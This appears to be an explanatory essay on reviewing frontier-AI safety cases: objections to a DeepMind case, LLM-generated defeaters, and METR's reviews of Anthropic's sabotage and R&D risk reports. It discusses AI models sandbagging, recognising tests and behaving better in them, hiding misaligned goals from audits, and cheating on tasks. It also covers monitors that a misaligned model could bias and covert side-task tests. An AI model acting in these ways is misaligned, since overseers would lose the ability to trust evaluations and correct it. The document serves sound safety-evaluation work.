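The two reviewers found that grading made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the grades themselves were not directly useful. The second judgment seems a little harsh, because the table shows that the dispute is mostly about what the results imply beyond the tests, so running the same tests again would do little to settle it.

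### The three counter-cases

The first counter-case is that DeepMind's evaluations cannot establish that the model lacks the two abilities. Any one of its six parts would suffice if it were strong enough. One is that the model may have been sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but, according to Barrett and colleagues, gave no argument that ruled it out. Another is that the tests record only what a model does, so they can't distinguish a model that lacks situational awareness from one that has it and chooses not to act on it.

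A third part would apply to almost any AI safety case. Systems that could cause severe harm typically need a probability of failure of around one in a billion, and the reviewers argue that no known method can demonstrate this by testing a system without examining how it works inside. Some simple arithmetic shows why. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that *p* is below one in a billion, that chance has to be at most 5% when *p* is exactly one in a billion:

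(1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ about 3 billion

To answer this objection, DeepMind would need either a different kind of evidence or a reason why a figure from conventional safety engineering is the wrong target for its model. A few more evaluations wouldn't be enough, however well designed.

The second counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or how they would shut the model down. The reviewers argue that AI systems are also harder to oversee than employees because they work faster, produce more than people can check, and may all make the same mistake, since many copies share the same weights. In DeepMind's own tests, models could sway people's decisions undetected 35–56% of the time. If AI systems help write the software that monitors them, the monitoring is no longer an independent safeguard.

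In the third counter-case, the reviewers object that DeepMind assessed only the model. Other safety-critical industries also assess the organisation and its processes. Without control over changes, for instance, test results for one version of a model may not apply to the next. The reviewers use the CrowdStrike outage again, and it fits this objection much better. They claim that uncontrolled changes can cause disasters even in a product that has passed its tests, so it doesn't matter that nobody intended any harm.

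The reviewers drew detailed diagrams for two of the counter-cases but left them out of the paper to save space. DeepMind can read the objections in prose but can't go through them element by element, the way the reviewers went through its argument.

### The limits of the review

The reviewers concluded that the potential harm was severe, that many people could be exposed to it and that it might be hard to control. A case for deploying such a system needs rigorous safety engineering, and they found important gaps in DeepMind's. They added that these gaps reflect the state of the field as a whole.

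They judged the case by the standard for one that supports a deployment, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it that way. If it was research, DeepMind can hardly be faulted for leaving out a hazard log or a target for reducing risk. Other findings don't depend on the purpose. The top claim is broader than the argument for it, and nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness are much alike.

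The reviewers also think a review should be an exchange, but this one was a single round with no reply from DeepMind. DeepMind might be able to answer some of the objections briefly, for example by sharing an unpublished description of the system. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early, asked for what was missing and saved themselves some of the work. The published list of defeaters records only the reviewers' objections, before anyone had tried to rebut them.

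### Objections written by AI models

Four person-months is a lot of work for one argument, whereas a language model can produce a list of objections in minutes. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a list is any good. They used GPT-4 to generate 171 defeaters for parts of two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and the other for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage by its own beam.

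Each defeater was supposed to state what was wrong, where in the argument the problem was and why it mattered. In one of the better ones, GPT-4 identified a claim that relied entirely on a single system for detecting beam loss, so a fault in that system could make the protection fail. A weaker one was that the car's "black box" radar and machine learning might not be effective, but it didn't identify a claim that this would affect.

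The developers of the two safety cases confirmed 25% of GPT-4's defeaters as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument. Viger (2025), in a talk also called *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, adds that about 52% were concrete about all three points and that only about 5% could not be fixed, for example because they were incoherent or irrelevant.

Viger also describes a study in which eight practitioners used the method while working on safety cases. They adopted about 32% of the generated defeaters. About 23% of the defeaters in the study came only from people, and about 30% came only from the model.

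In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) surveyed 14 works on using language models with assurance cases and concluded that nobody had yet shown the models to be effective. Six of the works tested whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had already written. The examples were small and came from academic papers published before the models' training data ended, so a model might have been repeating what it had read.

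This criticism is weaker against the 25% figure, because the developers judged whether each doubt was reasonable, not whether it matched one on an existing list. Graydon and Lehman also note that some published "defeaters" are things that can go wrong with a system, such as a power failure. An ordinary safety analysis should find those anyway, so a generated list may add less than its length suggests.

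### How far experts agree about a defeater

Experts often disagree about which generated objections are worth pursuing. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed the scores that two human reviewers gave to Viger and colleagues' defeaters. The reviewers scored the "what", "where" and "why" of each defeater separately, giving 0 if the part was missing or unacceptable, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable.

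Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the proportion of scores on which the reviewers agreed. *pₑ* is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each score. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

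| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | Large Hadron Collider |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | 0.383 | 0.167 |
| Where it is | 0.442 | 0.329 |
| Why it matters | −0.024 | 0.147 |

For the cruise control, the reviewers gave the same score for "why" to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Chance would have produced about 57%, so kappa is slightly negative. Chance agreement was high because both reviewers gave most defeaters a 2, which makes a high kappa harder to achieve. Still, two experts who disagree on 33 of 75 reasons don't share a clear standard for what a good reason is. They agreed most about where the problem lay, which is also the easiest part to check against the diagram.

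Rohlinger and colleagues then built an automatic grader in which BERT, an older language model, turns each defeater into numbers for a classifier. They trained it mainly on defeaters that the two reviewers had scored alike and tested it on ones they had scored differently. They report an average F1 score of 0.84 (F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1).

That figure is much less impressive than it looks, because an answer seems to count as correct if it matches either reviewer. When one reviewer has given a 1 and the other a 2, almost any answer counts. Against a single reviewer, the same grader's F1 scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. The grader also gave nearly everything a 2, including 40 of the 42 reasons in the cruise control test.

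Rohlinger and colleagues also report that the grader agreed with each reviewer more than the reviewers agreed with each other. But they had picked the test cases because the reviewers disagreed, so almost any third opinion would have done the same. A current language model might well be a better grader, but it would still need a standard, and these two experts didn't share one. A later reader would learn more from a record of both experts' scores than from a single automatic score.

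### Language models as reviewers

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had language models do a larger task: review whole assurance cases written in GSN. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now well behind the best models. Each model reviewed four published cases, including one for a pain-relief pump and one for part of Baidu's self-driving software.

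The models checked whether the argument was easy to follow, whether its structure was correct, and whether it was complete and unambiguous. They also looked for defeaters. With three prompt styles and five runs of each combination, there were 960 reviews. One human assessor scored them all from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful they were.

DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 when its prompt contained step-by-step instructions and an example of a finished review. GPT-4o did worst, averaging 3.59 when its prompt had neither. When the models looked for defeaters with step-by-step instructions, their average scores were excellent for informativeness, between 1.1 and 1.7, but worse for usefulness, between 2.7 and 3.55.

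DeepSeek-R1, for instance, generated the objection that two claims about the Baidu software relied on the same test logs, which might not cover both design and operation. Yu and colleagues call this a rebuttal, but in Pollock's terms it is undercutting, because the claims could be true and the logs accurate even if the logs cover too little to support the claims. The objection is useful because an engineer could check it by reading the logs, even though the model had not established whether the problem was real.

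Other objections were mistaken. The safety case for the pump uses the label G3 for two different goals, one about giving too much of the drug and one about giving too little. Only the first lacked support, but Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged both as unsupported. The models also flagged documents that the cases cited but Yu and colleagues couldn't supply. Outside reviewers also can't always tell whether evidence is missing or merely unpublished. Barrett and colleagues dealt with this by stating that DeepMind might have safety engineering documents that they had no access to.

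The models also rated the quality of each case, and their agreement with one another was close to chance. A multi-rater version of kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 across criteria and prompts. A developer that consults only one model could therefore have got quite a different verdict from another.

### What cheap objections do to review

Models like these make it easy to search for more objections, but people then have to sort the results. Suppose a model writes five objections to each of the 506 elements in the Large Hadron Collider case, and an engineer spends ten minutes on each objection. Reviewing all 2,530 would take about 420 hours, or more than ten working weeks. If a quarter were worth keeping, as in Viger and colleagues' study, the engineer would keep about 630 and discard about 1,900.

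Viger considers a mistaken objection from an AI model a fairly safe kind of error. A model's false claim that a car's brakes work at night gives an engineer false confidence, while a mistaken objection creates only false doubt and makes people too cautious. This is right about a single objection, but someone who has rejected hundreds of bad ones may stop reading carefully and reject a good one. Barrett and colleagues list this problem, alert fatigue, among the reasons not to rely on people to oversee AI systems.

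Graydon and Lehman's criticisms on this point don't depend on how capable the models are. Supervising a model's output is a different task from doing the analysis oneself, and they point out that nobody knows how well people supervise. They also suggest comparing the models with simpler aids, such as a checklist of common defeaters. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, asks whether people produce good cases because they struggle or despite it. If engineers come to understand their system by struggling, a ready-made list of objections could make the safety case longer but leave them understanding the system less.

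It would help if people looked for objections before seeing the ones a model generates. The practitioners in Viger's study found the generated defeaters most useful as a check after a first pass. Barrett and colleagues read DeepMind's case separately before discussing it, for a similar reason. People who have seen someone else's list tend to think along the same lines.

Better models could do more of the sorting themselves, but the reviewer would then need evidence that they don't discard serious objections. In a review of frontier AI, the model that sorts the objections could also be the model under review or one closely related to it. If that model were misaligned, it would have a reason to leave out the most important objections. A developer can reduce this risk by also using another company's model and having people check a sample of what each model discards.

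A record of objections should show who or what raised each one. Readers need this to weigh the objections properly, because fifty objections from one model are not fifty independent opinions. Gohar and colleagues' defeater cards have fields for the source of a defeater and the expertise behind it. For a generated objection, the entry also needs the model's version, the prompt and the documents the model was given, since a model that hasn't been given the evidence may generate the objection that there is none. A completed card is no longer a sign that someone thought hard about an objection, because a model can fill in every field in seconds.

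Generated objections also fit badly with the rules of Assurance 2.0, under which any defeater leaves its target unsupported until someone deals with it. Adding 2,530 of them to the diagram at once would leave the whole argument unsupported. It makes more sense to log them as suggestions until a person adopts one and takes responsibility for explaining, defending or withdrawing it. Rejected suggestions should stay in the log, because the next model to review the case will probably raise them again.

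## METR's claim-by-claim record of disagreement with Anthropic

When the evaluation organisation METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, it picks out the main claims, rates each one in a table, and lists its objections claim by claim, often quoting the sentence it disputes. It does this because the reports are prose and have no diagram to attach objections to.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February 2026, concludes that this risk is "very low but not negligible". It makes four general claims about the model and then examines eight pathways to harm, such as sabotaging safety research or poisoning the training data of later models.

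### How METR rates a claim

METR asks three questions about each claim:

- **Adequacy of information:** did Anthropic explain its evidence clearly, or did it leave gaps that it could easily fill?
- **Analytical rigor:** does the reasoning support the claim, and is Anthropic realistic about how strong the evidence is?
- **Agreement:** does METR itself think there is strong evidence for the claim, in the risk report or elsewhere?

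It also grades each objection by how much it matters:

- **Minor:** the objection is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion.
- **Significant:** it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim or sub-claim, but METR doesn't think it affects the key conclusion.
- **Critical:** it is likely to affect the key conclusion.

The worst objection to a claim determines its rating for information or rigor. A claim with any number of minor objections but no significant ones is rated "sufficient", while a single significant objection makes the rating "significant issue(s)". METR doesn't define its levels of agreement, which in this review are "agree", "mostly agree" and "uncertain".

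A rating of "sufficient" for information means that Anthropic presented its evidence clearly and could not easily have added much, not that METR found the evidence strong enough. If a claim needs an experiment that nobody has run, METR tends to record this as a problem with rigor. For example, METR objected that Anthropic had not directly measured how well Opus 4.6 can reason without making its reasoning readable.

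METR seldom argues that a claim is false, so most of its objections are undercutting defeaters rather than rebutting ones.

### The ratings for Claude Opus 4.6

These are some of METR's ratings from March 2026, with the claims shortened:

| Claim | Analytical rigor | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall: the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Significant issue(s) | Sufficient | Agree |
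| Claim 1: models trained by Anthropic's current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| Claim 2: the alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| Claim 3: Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from such an assessment | Significant issue(s) | Sufficient | Uncertain |
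| Claim 4: limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards | Significant issue(s) | Sufficient | Agree |
| Pathway 4: poisoning the training data of future models adds little expected risk | Significant issue(s) | Sufficient | Mostly agree |

A coherent misaligned goal is one the model pursues consistently across many situations. The alignment assessment is the set of tests and investigations Anthropic uses to look for such goals.

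METR rated fifteen claims. It agreed with ten, mostly agreed with four and was uncertain about one. Seven of the fifteen had a significant problem with rigor, and none had a critical one.

Rating rigor and agreement separately is useful for a claim like Claim 4. METR thought the claim was true but found that Anthropic's argument for it lacked important measurements. A single score could not have recorded both judgements.

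METR defines an objection as critical only if it is likely to affect the key conclusion, so a reviewer who agrees with that conclusion will hardly ever find a critical objection. Reporting no critical issues therefore adds little information beyond the reviewer's agreement. The grade "significant" also has to cover everything from an objection that slightly weakens a sub-claim to one that invalidates it.

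"Agree" is vague here because Anthropic did not attach a number to "very low", so METR and Anthropic could both accept the phrase while having quite different probabilities in mind. Anthropic (2025) had explained in its pilot risk report that it didn't understand the pathways well enough to reach a consensus on a precise probability.

Claim 3 is the only claim that METR rated "uncertain", and METR raised three significant objections to it. The first is that models may recognise Anthropic's tests as artificial. The second is that the tests may have missed misbehaviour similar in severity to some that people had already observed. The third is that all the evidence for Claim 3, taken together, does not strongly support it. METR needed to list this third objection because its grading system has no rule for combining objections.

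In Anthropic's list of key claims, Claim 3 is about hiding "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", but METR's table has only "misaligned goals". METR may have copied the shorter wording from another passage. The possibility of more undetected cheating, for example, counts directly against this broader version of the claim, but much less against Anthropic's narrower one. METR notes that the observed behaviour was less severe than coherent misalignment. Readers would need to know which version METR was uncertain about.

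METR also worked out by hand how its doubts about the alignment assessment affected other claims. It rated three of the eight pathways "mostly agree" because Anthropic's arguments about them rely on that assessment. Under Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater for Claim 3 would have left everything that depended on it unsupported, perhaps including the conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

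### One objection from start to finish

One of METR's minor objections concerned Subversion Strategy, a test meant to show whether a model could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it, yet still misbehave at least once in a larger deployment. Anthropic did not give the score, and wrote that it had no confidence in the results because it had clearly failed to get Opus 4.6 to perform at its best.

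METR objected that Anthropic should state the score anyway, and graded the omission a minor issue with the adequacy of information. Anthropic then confirmed privately that the performance was low. METR changed the label from "minor issue" to "issue resolved by private correspondence", which it uses when Anthropic has given it an answer that is not in the risk report. METR kept the entry in its review of the February version, with the original grade and a summary of the answer.

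Anthropic then added information about this to its revised report. In the March review, METR moved the entry from the main list to an appendix of removed issues, so readers can still find the sentence METR disputed, the original grade, the reply and the reason for the change.

The reply addressed only METR's question. A low score on a test that failed to bring out the model's abilities is weak evidence that the model lacks them. Anthropic had already said that it didn't trust the result, so the objection was about reporting, and resolving it did not strengthen Claim 3.

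METR downgraded another objection but kept it open. In reinforcement learning, an "environment" is a set of tasks with rules for scoring them. Anthropic had asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, to rate each environment from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage power-seeking or attempts to change the wider world. None of the scores was above 18, but the check failed to run on a "small minority" of environments.

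METR first graded the lack of information about this check as significant. After Anthropic privately shared more about the results, some additional scans and a human review, METR reduced the grade to minor. It also reported that the "small minority" was 4%. Staff had done a basic review of these environments and found that they didn't seem more worrying than the rest.

METR's remaining disagreement was mostly a request that Anthropic's prompt ask more explicitly about what the scoring rules reward. Anthropic had published the prompt, so readers can judge this. The prompt does tell the model to look at the reward structure, but the opening instruction and the top of the scoring scale are about "goal specifications". METR's request therefore seems reasonable, and "minor" seems the right grade for it.

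### Two reviews of two versions

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the company published the risk report on 10 February. METR's official review started a day later:

- **11 February:** Anthropic shares the report with METR, including the passages it is withholding from the public.
- **25 February:** METR sends Anthropic a draft of its review.
- **3 March:** Anthropic sends METR a revised report.
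- **4 March:** METR finishes updating its review and sends both versions to Anthropic for a check before publication.

METR could have published only the updated review. By publishing both, it let readers see which objections the revision had answered:

| Entries in the review | February version | March version |
|---|---|---|
| Significant issues | 8 | 6 |
| Minor issues | 15 | 9 |
| Issues resolved by private correspondence | 3 | 2 |

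One of the two significant issues METR removed concerned Claim 1. Anthropic's argument had dealt mainly with misalignment that arises in reinforcement learning. METR had pointed out that misalignment could also arise earlier, when a model learns to predict text or imitate examples. After removing this objection, METR changed its ratings of Claim 1 from "significant issue(s)" and "mostly agree" to "sufficient" and "agree". No other rating changed.

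The other significant objection was that Anthropic should state more clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally in claims that a test could prove false. Removing this objection did not change the rating of Claim 4, which still faced another significant objection, so a reader who looked only at the tables would miss the improvement.

METR's summary doesn't quite match its list here. In March, METR still included a lack of falsifiable predictions in one of its two major disagreements, along with Anthropic's reliance on a small staff survey. METR may have meant a narrower complaint about predicting which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete, or it may have left the old sentence in.

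Two of the six minor issues that METR removed were only about Anthropic making a claim without explaining its reasoning, which an author can often fix by adding a paragraph. Others were about substance. For example, METR had objected that Anthropic's overall assessment covered only use inside the company, and so left out the possibility that misalignment could spread among copies of the model used outside and then into the company.

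METR also made small changes that the appendix doesn't itemise. In February, it wrote that the differences between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were "significant enough" to prevent strong reassurance from the older model's behaviour. In March, it called them "plausibly significant enough" and no longer asked for experimental evidence on the point. METR explains in general terms that it edited some entries where Anthropic had resolved part of a disagreement, but readers can find this change only by comparing the two documents.

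METR doesn't number its objections, which makes that comparison harder than it needs to be. Readers have to match them by subject or by the sentence METR quotes from Anthropic. An identifier for each objection would also let others refer to it after Anthropic rewords the disputed sentence.

In a note accompanying the reviews, METR (2026) recommends the February one because it covers the report as METR originally received it. The advice is also sensible because METR was still expecting Anthropic to update the public report, so a reader comparing it with the March review would have found several of the public report's weaknesses missing from the main list of objections. METR promised a further review if changes in the updated public report materially affected its opinions.

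METR also published an updated version of a later review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

### The 2025 pilot and Anthropic's internal review

METR first used this approach in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR asked the same three questions but labeled a claim with a significant objection "non-critical". The newer label, "significant issue(s)", is better because many people would take "non-critical" to mean unimportant.

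The pilot review is a less complete record. An earlier version contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published one contains 9 minor and 3 significant. METR gives these totals but doesn't list the objections that were dropped. There were at least eleven, and probably more, because some issues in the published version were new. METR says Anthropic addressed many of its points by revising the report and answered others verbally or in writing, but readers can't tell which weaknesses Anthropic fixed and which it only explained to METR.

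Anthropic published the pilot report on 28 October 2025 with a review by METR and an internal review by its Alignment Stress-Testing team, written by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. Bowman (2025) reports in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the internal team had access to all the same information as the report's authors, checked the facts and did its own analysis of many of the results. The team disagreed with some of the framing and METR disagreed about details, but both accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low.

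Publishing the two reviews side by side lets readers compare critics with different advantages. Anthropic's staff know the company's systems and can find out who would respond to an alert, while METR doesn't work for the company whose model it is judging. The reviews aren't completely independent, though, because Anthropic gave METR a draft of the internal review shortly after METR began its own in August. Seeing the draft gave METR useful information, but it also made METR's agreement with the internal team weaker evidence.

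One clear advantage of the 2025 arrangement over the 2026 one was that readers could see the objections to the pilot report on the day it came out. Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 report before METR had officially started its review.

### The dispute about evaluation awareness

METR's main disagreement in both years concerned evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that can tell tests from real use might behave better in tests, which would make good results poor evidence of its behaviour elsewhere.

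In the pilot report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unlikely to have distorted the assessment by recognising tests and behaving well in them. To do so, the model would have had to recognise tests reliably across hundreds of simulated scenarios, never misbehave in them, and never reveal that it was reasoning about the decision. Anthropic considered such consistency implausible because it had separately argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks.

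METR replied that recognising a test might not be a complex task, in which case a limit on what the model can conceal during complex tasks doesn't apply. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without the evaluations making this obvious. It considered this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, and didn't think the possibility led to significant sabotage risk.

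Anthropic emphasised how many varied tests the model would have to get through, while METR emphasised how easily the model might recognise each one as a test. Passing hundreds of tests is strong evidence against deception if each test is a separate chance to catch the model, but much weaker evidence if the model can recognise most of them by the same obvious features.

In about 5% of the conversations from Anthropic's automated audit, there were clear written signs that Opus 4 knew it was in a test, and its behaviour changed little in those cases. This doesn't address METR's concern, which was about awareness that leaves no written sign. Anthropic claimed only that the result gave "a slight additional assurance", which seems fair.

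METR and Anthropic also disagreed about how much to conclude from exercises with "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to test whether auditors notice. Anthropic's methods had caught the problem in both exercises it had run. METR was not surprised, because the misbehaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger. It wanted to know whether Anthropic would catch something rare or subtle. Anthropic had already acknowledged that strong model organisms are difficult to make and that misalignment can take many other forms.

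By 2026, Anthropic was relying on tests that it generated anew for each run and could adapt when a model did something surprising. METR thought models could probably recognise these tests as artificial too. METR wanted Anthropic to measure how often they did and how this affected their behaviour, and until then it considered the results "not very informative".

METR's second reason for doubt was that the alignment assessment had missed some of Opus 4.6's misbehavior, so it may have missed other problems too. While measuring the model's abilities, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs.

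That argument has some force, but METR's evidence for it is uneven. METR used different infrastructure and different procedures for detecting cheating with the two models, and it calls its other comparison "not rigorous". One of the misaligned behaviours it lists, Opus 4.6's over-eagerness when using graphical interfaces, came from Anthropic's own system card, so Anthropic already knew about it. METR accepts that none of this is a strong sign of coherent misaligned goals.

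METR and Anthropic disagree less about future models. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that models in the relatively near future might be able to intentionally subvert many of its alignment assessments. It had recently seen warning signs in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. So Anthropic accepted that evaluation awareness could undermine its methods, but denied that this had happened yet. The kind of measurements METR recommended could show which of them was right about a particular model.

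### How Anthropic responded

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the company's most direct response to the two reviews. The team "largely" agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern. It thought that more time and discussion could have productively resolved some of the disagreements, but it chose to publish without waiting for consensus on difficult questions. It listed possible improvements in an appendix.

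Their announcement doesn't identify the concerns that the team rejected, so someone comparing the report with METR's list can't tell whether Anthropic left an objection unanswered because it disagreed, ran out of time or planned to do the work later.

Anthropic changed some of its practices. METR had asked whether training had put pressure on the models' written reasoning, since a model that learns to avoid certain statements may stop revealing what influences its behaviour. Anthropic says it discovered internal miscommunications through these questions. It had already moved away from such pressure in newer models, and it says working with METR sped up some of the changes. Bowman and colleagues say they also revised their threat models substantially as a result of the two reviews and the drafting process.

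In 2026, Anthropic answered METR's questions on more than two dozen points and produced a revised report six days after receiving the draft review. METR thought the changes to the text answered eight of its open objections. The objections to Claim 3 remained, as did one about the conditions under which the report applies to later models. Answering the objections about evaluation awareness would probably have required new experiments.

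Bowman says that Anthropic and METR needed several attempts to set up the outside review, including what METR should ask for, which files it should see and what form the answers should take. Bowman thinks the result was a serious and independent assessment, and notes that METR has no financial relationship with Anthropic. METR was reviewing Bowman's own work, but the number of objections it published supports Bowman's view.

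METR's format has no place for Anthropic to reply in its own words. Readers learn of its responses through METR's summaries, changes to the risk report, or general statements like the one by Bowman and colleagues. METR could add a short reply from Anthropic under each open objection. This would help most with Claim 3, where METR's three objections and its rating stayed the same between the two reviews.

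### What readers have to take on trust

When METR labels an issue as privately resolved, it varies in how much of the answer it shares with readers. For Subversion Strategy, METR reports that the performance was low. It also suggested that Anthropic check whether models explain their decisions to cheat on impossible tasks, and it reports Anthropic's answer that they generally do. But when METR dropped a minor objection about why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models, it said only that Anthropic had shared some information about the cause, so readers can't assess the explanation.

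A private answer can also create a new doubt. METR had questioned Anthropic's results on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that its experiments had some methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's abilities but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. The objection was still graded minor, and readers could learn only from METR's explanation beneath the grade that the answer had eased one concern and raised another.

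For the pilot, METR asked for information more systematically, giving Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests, and another was that Anthropic had not withheld anything researchers would consider essential. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers. It also arranged to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to check for misrepresentations. By the time of publication it had interviewed only one, whose account did not differ substantially.

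METR could not directly verify everything Anthropic told it. For example, it had no independent way to check Anthropic's estimates of how much more "effective compute" went into Opus 4 than into earlier models, although Anthropic explained some of its method. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. The estimates mattered because Anthropic's argument relied partly on the models being similar.

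In one checklist answer, Anthropic said that training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic attributes the problem to miscommunication, and nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest. But if METR had accepted that answer, the mistake would probably have stayed in the record as a resolved issue.

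Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some answers private. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR read all five passages Anthropic had withheld from the public. It thought that publishing any of them in full would harm Anthropic somewhat without much improving public understanding of the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm. METR also assessed whether the withheld text was material to any of its disagreements, and reported that the text didn't greatly influence its conclusions. It didn't make the same assessment of everything Anthropic had told it privately. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review's publication.

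METR could help readers judge privately resolved issues, without revealing their content, by stating what kind of evidence resolved each one. An employee's statement deserves less confidence than a document, and a document deserves less than data METR has analysed itself. METR already does something like this when it reports that Anthropic shared the results of additional scans. If it did so every time, readers could at least tell whether METR dropped an objection because it had checked something or because it believed an answer.

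## Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the argument for it

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about sabotage but disputed parts of the argument for it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's case on a second risk from the same model, it found the argument much weaker but still agreed with the conclusion.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) covers the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed that this risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's original report to rely on.

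### What METR accepted and what it didn't

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how automated research could upset the balance of power between countries, or between people and AI systems. The argument that Opus 4.6 poses little risk of this kind goes roughly as follows:

1. Opus 4.6 is not close to being able to fully automate AI research.
2. AI research is an early proxy for research in other important fields, so the model is not close to automating those either.
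3. A model that can't fully automate research poses very little risk of this kind.

METR agreed with the claim about the model's abilities and with the conclusion, but it was "uncertain" whether the claim was enough to establish the conclusion. It had reached the same conclusion through its own argument.

It described step 2 as probably right but lacking an argument, which would ideally include evidence comparing several fields. Its stronger objection was to step 3. Progress could speed up enormously without full automation, for example if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of the research.

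This objection has since become more pressing. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. This makes step 3 a bad one to reuse for later models, though it doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was dangerous in February.

### The survey of sixteen employees

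Anthropic's automated tests could no longer show that Opus 4.6 fell short of an entry-level researcher. On one set of research tasks, for example, a score below 0.6 would have counted as showing this, and the model scored 0.613. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey, in which it asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could probably be made into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher with three months of improvements to the software and tools around the model. Anthropic reported in the model's system card that none of them believed it could.

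Initially, 11 people said this was unlikely, 3 said it was likely, and 2 said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more positive answers. The blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's explanation in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Several of the five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with their positive ones, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic said that all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

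It was reasonable to question answers that seemed to contradict each other. But Anthropic doesn't report questioning any of the eleven who said "unlikely", and some of them may have misunderstood the threshold too. Correcting mistakes on only one side pushes the total towards zero. thezvi also suspects the follow-up reminded people how important it was not to say yes. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

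One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". If so, Anthropic had a good reason to discard the answer but not to count it as a no. METR suggested reporting that one participant had not answered directly and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50%.

The difference between 0 of 16 and 0 of 15 is tiny. It matters more that Anthropic's summary of the survey in the *Risk Report* gives only the final result. Almost a third of the participants had first answered the other way, but readers could learn this only from the system card.

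METR's other objections would apply even if Anthropic had counted perfectly:

| METR's objection to the survey | Grade |
|---|---|
| The lowest possible answer covers everything from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| Staff may be poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | Significant (original review only) |
| Anthropic followed up selectively with people whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
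| The survey's title and wording may have encouraged low answers | Minor |
| There were only 16 participants | Minor |
| Anthropic's summary left out that the improvements were to be "modest" | Minor (original review only) |

The first of these seems the most serious. If all sixteen people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and the result would still have been unanimous. thezvi argues that even a 10% chance should be enough to trigger Anthropic's stricter safeguards. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

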